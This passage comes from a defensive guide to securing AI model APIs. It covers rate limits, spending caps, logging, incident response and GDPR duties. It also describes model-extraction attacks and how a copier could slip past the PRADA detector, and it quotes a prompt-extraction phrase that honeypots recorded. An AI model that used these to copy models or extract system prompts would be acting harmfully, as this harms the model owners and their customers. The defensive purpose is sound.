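| Copying its decisions from labels alone | About 1,000 queries | 16 minutes | None |
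| Recovering all logits for one prompt with a bias and log-probabilities | 25,000 queries | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| Copying a language model's behaviour | 100 million prompts | 3.2 years | 12 days |
| Estimating a model's size with NightVision | $2 \times 10^{11}$ text tokens | 38 years | 4.6 months |

No usable limit stops the 51 queries, because a broker may send 200 real applications in a day. The lender has to protect the classifier by choosing what each response contains. Limits are much more useful against the attacks in the last two rows, but only if they are strict. The highest standard limit that Anthropic publishes is 2 million output tokens a minute for most models, and at that rate $2 \times 10^{11}$ tokens take 69 days. (The attack wouldn't work on Claude, which returns no log-probabilities.)

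### Callers who switch accounts

Per-caller limits work only if the gateway can identify repeat callers, but 19.1% of the routes that Hou, Wang and colleagues traced can switch accounts. One project, Antigravity-Tools-LS, uses the first account on its list that still has quota for the requested model. Another, Aurora, needs no account because it uses ChatGPT's free logged-out access. Bot checks don't fully solve the problem either, since 195 routes (12.3%) included code to handle them.

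Opening many accounts is also common outside these projects. The payments company Stripe suspected this in 7.4% of the sign-ups it analysed at AI companies, according to a report that Hou, Wang and colleagues cite.

The owner can make extra accounts less valuable by giving new accounts low usage limits. Anthropic starts some new organizations below its standard limits and raises them as the account builds a history. If a new account gets 50 requests a day, someone who wants 100,000 a day needs 2,000 accounts. Requiring a payment card makes each account harder to get. The lender hardly has this problem, because it signs a contract with every broker.

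Network addresses are a poor substitute for accounts. A home connection with IPv6 usually comes with at least $2^{64}$ addresses, so the gateway should count the whole block (a /64) as one caller. With IPv4, hundreds of people in an office or on a mobile network may share one address, so a strict limit per address would lock most of them out.

### Spending caps that stop use, and budgets that only warn

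A spending cap should stop use when the bill reaches a set amount, but some controls with similar names only send an email. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both a spend alert, which lets traffic continue, and a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. The owner has to switch on the hard limit separately after entering the amount. Anthropic pauses accounts at a monthly cap, which is $500 at its Start level, and lets owners set a lower one. Google's *Billing* describes similar caps for single projects and whole billing accounts.

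Azure OpenAI has no hard spending limit, and Microsoft says stopping the service automatically requires custom development. Azure's budgets also react slowly. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial*, cost data usually arrives after 8 to 24 hours, and Azure compares it with the budget every 24 hours. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates its budgets at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. An AWS budget can trigger an action, such as applying a policy that denies certain permissions, but the owner has to set this up. *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* warns that alerts alone don't stop spending.

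Owners can also build their own spending cap. *How to enforce per-user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes basing the cap on either exact billing data, which is about an hour old, or estimates from request logs, which take seconds.

The delay matters because use continues in the meantime. The flood from the cost estimates costs $12 a minute.

| Control | Delay before it reacts | Cost of the flood in that time |
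|---|---|---|
| Owner-built cap using request logs | Seconds | A few dollars |
| Google's project cap | About 10 minutes | About $120 |
| Owner-built cap using billing data | About an hour | About $720 |
| AWS budget | 8 to 12 hours between updates | $5,760 to $8,640 |
| Azure budget | 8 to 48 hours | $5,760 to $34,560 |

If a budget only sends alerts, the delay also includes the time until somebody reads the email. OpenAI doesn't say how long its own delay is, but it says that spending can slightly exceed the limit.

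A ten-minute delay in enforcing a spending cap can be too long. The Google customer in The Register's story was charged about half of his $10,138 bill in five minutes, or roughly $1,000 a minute. At that rate, a ten-minute delay costs about $10,000, which may be why the spending caps he said he had set didn't help him. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* holds users responsible for what they spend during the delay. Batch jobs and agent sessions can also run past the cap.

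### One month at the software company

Suppose the company's chat page answers 1,000 questions a day at 0.7 cents each, or $210 in a 30-day month. The company sets a monthly hard cap of $500 with its provider. On the first of the month, a flood of requests begins that costs $12 a minute. Spending reaches the cap in 42 minutes, and a ten-minute delay in enforcing the cap would bring the bill to about $620. The page then stays down for the rest of the month unless somebody raises the cap.

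A daily ceiling of $15 at the company's own gateway works better. It pays for about 2,140 questions, twice the normal daily number. The flood uses it up in 75 seconds, but the page works again the next day, and gateway spending can't exceed $465 a month. The $500 cap still limits spending on requests that bypass the gateway, such as those made with a stolen key.

An employee who lifts a spending cap during an attack just to restore service could leave it unprotected for weeks. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that a manually lifted cap won't trigger again that month unless someone also raises the amount. Each cap also covers only one service in one project, and machines that are already running continue to cost money.

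Prepaid credit limits losses too, because all of a billing account's Gemini keys stop working when the balance reaches zero. Automatic top-ups undo this protection, so an owner who uses them should set Google's monthly limit on top-ups. The balance can still go below zero if the billing data is late.

How a cap works can change without the owner noticing. Willison (2024), a software developer, welcomed OpenAI's new project caps in May 2024 because they rejected requests over the limit and so made it safe to publish an odd demo. A later post on OpenAI's forum, *Project limits not being respected*, reports that OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the limits now only sent notifications. OpenAI's current documentation describes hard limits again. The owner can check whether a cap blocks requests by setting a very low one on a test project and exceeding it.

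### What to log and when to raise an alarm

For each request, the gateway should record the time, caller, network address, route, model, status code, response time and number of input and output tokens. Elzer and colleagues grouped the requests their decoys received into sessions, each with the same address and program name and no gap longer than 30 minutes. The same grouping helps an owner follow what a visitor did, but it fails if the visitor changes addresses.

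| Sign | What may be happening | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A request for the model list before any prompt | A stranger is looking for models to use | Many chat programs fetch the list when they start |
| Trivial sums, or instructions to repeat or reverse text | A script is testing whether a model answers | The owner's own monitoring does the same |
| Model names that contain file paths or internal addresses | Somebody is looking for a flaw | There is hardly ever one |
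| Answers that suddenly become much longer | A programmer is using the support bot for code | The company has added a feature |
| A known key in a new country or network | Somebody has stolen the key | The customer has moved a server |
| Inputs spread evenly over the possible range, or differing in one number | Somebody is copying the model or searching for a rule | A broker is trying out different loan terms |
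| Many new accounts that send similar requests | One caller has opened all of them | A class of students has signed up |

The Danish decoys received 55 download requests that gave a file path instead of a model name, and some of the paths pointed to cloud credentials or private SSH keys. They also received 138 prompts that asked the model for earlier text, with wording such as "Print everything above this line". An owner can search for both kinds of request in minutes.

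Lists of known bad addresses are less helpful. Of the addresses Elzer and colleagues recorded, 65% contacted only one of the four decoys, so a list from one server would miss many of the visitors to another.

An unusual rate of spending should trigger an automatic response, because every minute costs money and a brief interruption does little harm. Most other signs should only prompt someone to investigate. If one of the lender's 500 brokers is copying the classifier, an alarm that flags that broker and 1% of the honest ones would flag about six brokers, five of them innocent.

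### Detecting queries meant to copy a model

In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, recommends logins and rate limits to make model theft "traceable and slower", along with alerts on unusual clusters of heavy use. These measures are sensible, but they wouldn't catch someone who copies a model with 51 queries.

Patterns in a caller's queries can also help reveal abuse. PRADA (Juuti et al., 2019) measures how far each query is from the caller's earlier ones. For ordinary users these distances roughly follow a bell curve, but artificial queries designed to explore a model tend to produce a different shape. PRADA detected every earlier attack it was tested on, without false alarms, but these tests used image classifiers.

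A copier who knows about such a detector can get around it:

- Mixing in ordinary queries makes the distances look normal, though the copier then needs more queries overall.
- Real records look like a customer's data because they are the same kind of data. Atli and colleagues reported soon after PRADA that a copier with realistic data could steal complex image models and evade the defences known at the time.
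- With many accounts, each account sends too few queries for a statistical test.

A detector may catch a careless copier who sends the lender 1,000 invented applicants that differ in one number, but it offers little protection against a broker who can use plenty of genuine applications instead.

### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

Prompts are the best evidence of what a caller wanted, but they can also contain customers' contracts, medical details and passwords, so storing them gives an intruder much more to steal. If the lender stores every query, it creates a second copy of every applicant's financial information.

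The software company can spot most of the signs in the table without the full text of prompts. It could keep prompts for 14 days, in a separate store that only two or three people can open, and the other details of each request for 90 days. A hash of each prompt, made with a secret key, lets the company find exact repeats after it has deleted the text. Keeping request details for only two weeks would be risky, because the attacker had been using METR's credits for three weeks.

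The company should keep the prompts from flagged sessions until it has investigated them, in case it needs them as evidence.

### What to do after an incident

One person should take charge and write down the time of every step. The steps are in order of urgency, but a large enough team can do several at the same time.

1. **Cut off access.** Close the port at the firewall or disable the stolen key. The owner should leave the machine switched on if possible, because its memory may contain evidence that disappears when it shuts down.
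2. **Save the logs.** Copy the gateway's logs, the machine's disk and the provider's usage records to a place the attacker can't reach. Deleting a Docker container normally deletes its logs too.
3. **Replace credentials.** This includes every key and password the exposed machine could read, as well as the one that the attacker used. Keys that the attacker added also have to go.
4. **Find out which data was within reach.** List what each open route, tool and document search could return, then check the logs for requests that returned it. Missing logs don't show that nobody looked.
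5. **Fix the cause.** That may be a listening address, an old software version or a broken login. If the attacker could run code, rebuild the machine from a clean copy.
6. **Contact the provider about the bill.** Send the dates, the affected key and the usage records, and ask for a written answer before the payment is due.
7. **Check for a legal duty to notify.** The deadline may already be running.
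8. **Test again from outside.** Repeat the tests for open ports and logins over IPv4 and IPv6.

Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organization responsible for personal data to notify the supervisory authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The organization needn't do so if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires it to tell the people affected as well. A company that handles personal data on another's behalf must inform that company of a breach without undue delay.

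A team that discovers a breach at 9 a.m. on Monday therefore has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report it, and can send missing details later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so owners should check which version is in force.

If strangers only used the software company's model to write code, the incident may not involve personal data, and there may be nothing to report under the GDPR. If they could look up orders or read other customers' conversations, the company should assume that it has a duty to notify unless it checks and finds otherwise. Contracts and laws elsewhere may also require notice.

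The owner should watch the repaired server closely for at least a few weeks. Returning visitors to the Danish decoys came back over an average of six to eight days, and some kept returning for nearly the whole 84 days.

### A plan for endpoints that stay anonymous

Some endpoints, such as a research group's demonstration or the lender's public eligibility check, have to work without a login. The owner can prepare for abuse by deciding what strangers could take and how much of the owner's money they could spend.

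The endpoint should run on its own machine or cloud project, with its own key and nothing else worth stealing. Its model should have no tools and no private text in its context. The lender could train a much simpler classifier for the public page and return only "likely", "uncertain" or "unlikely". Anyone who copied that classifier would not get the model that makes the loan decisions.

A research group with a $300 budget for a 30-day demonstration can spend $10 a day, which pays for about 1,430 answers at 0.7 cents each. If the group limits each network address to 20 answers a day, someone with 72 addresses can still use up the whole allowance each morning. That would be a nuisance for honest visitors, but the group would spend no more than the $300 it had planned. When the allowance runs out, the page can show saved examples instead of an error.

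The page should include a notice of how long visitors' text is kept and a request not to enter personal details. The demonstration should also have a named owner and shut down automatically on a set date unless that person renews it. Otherwise it may still be running after the researcher who built it has left.
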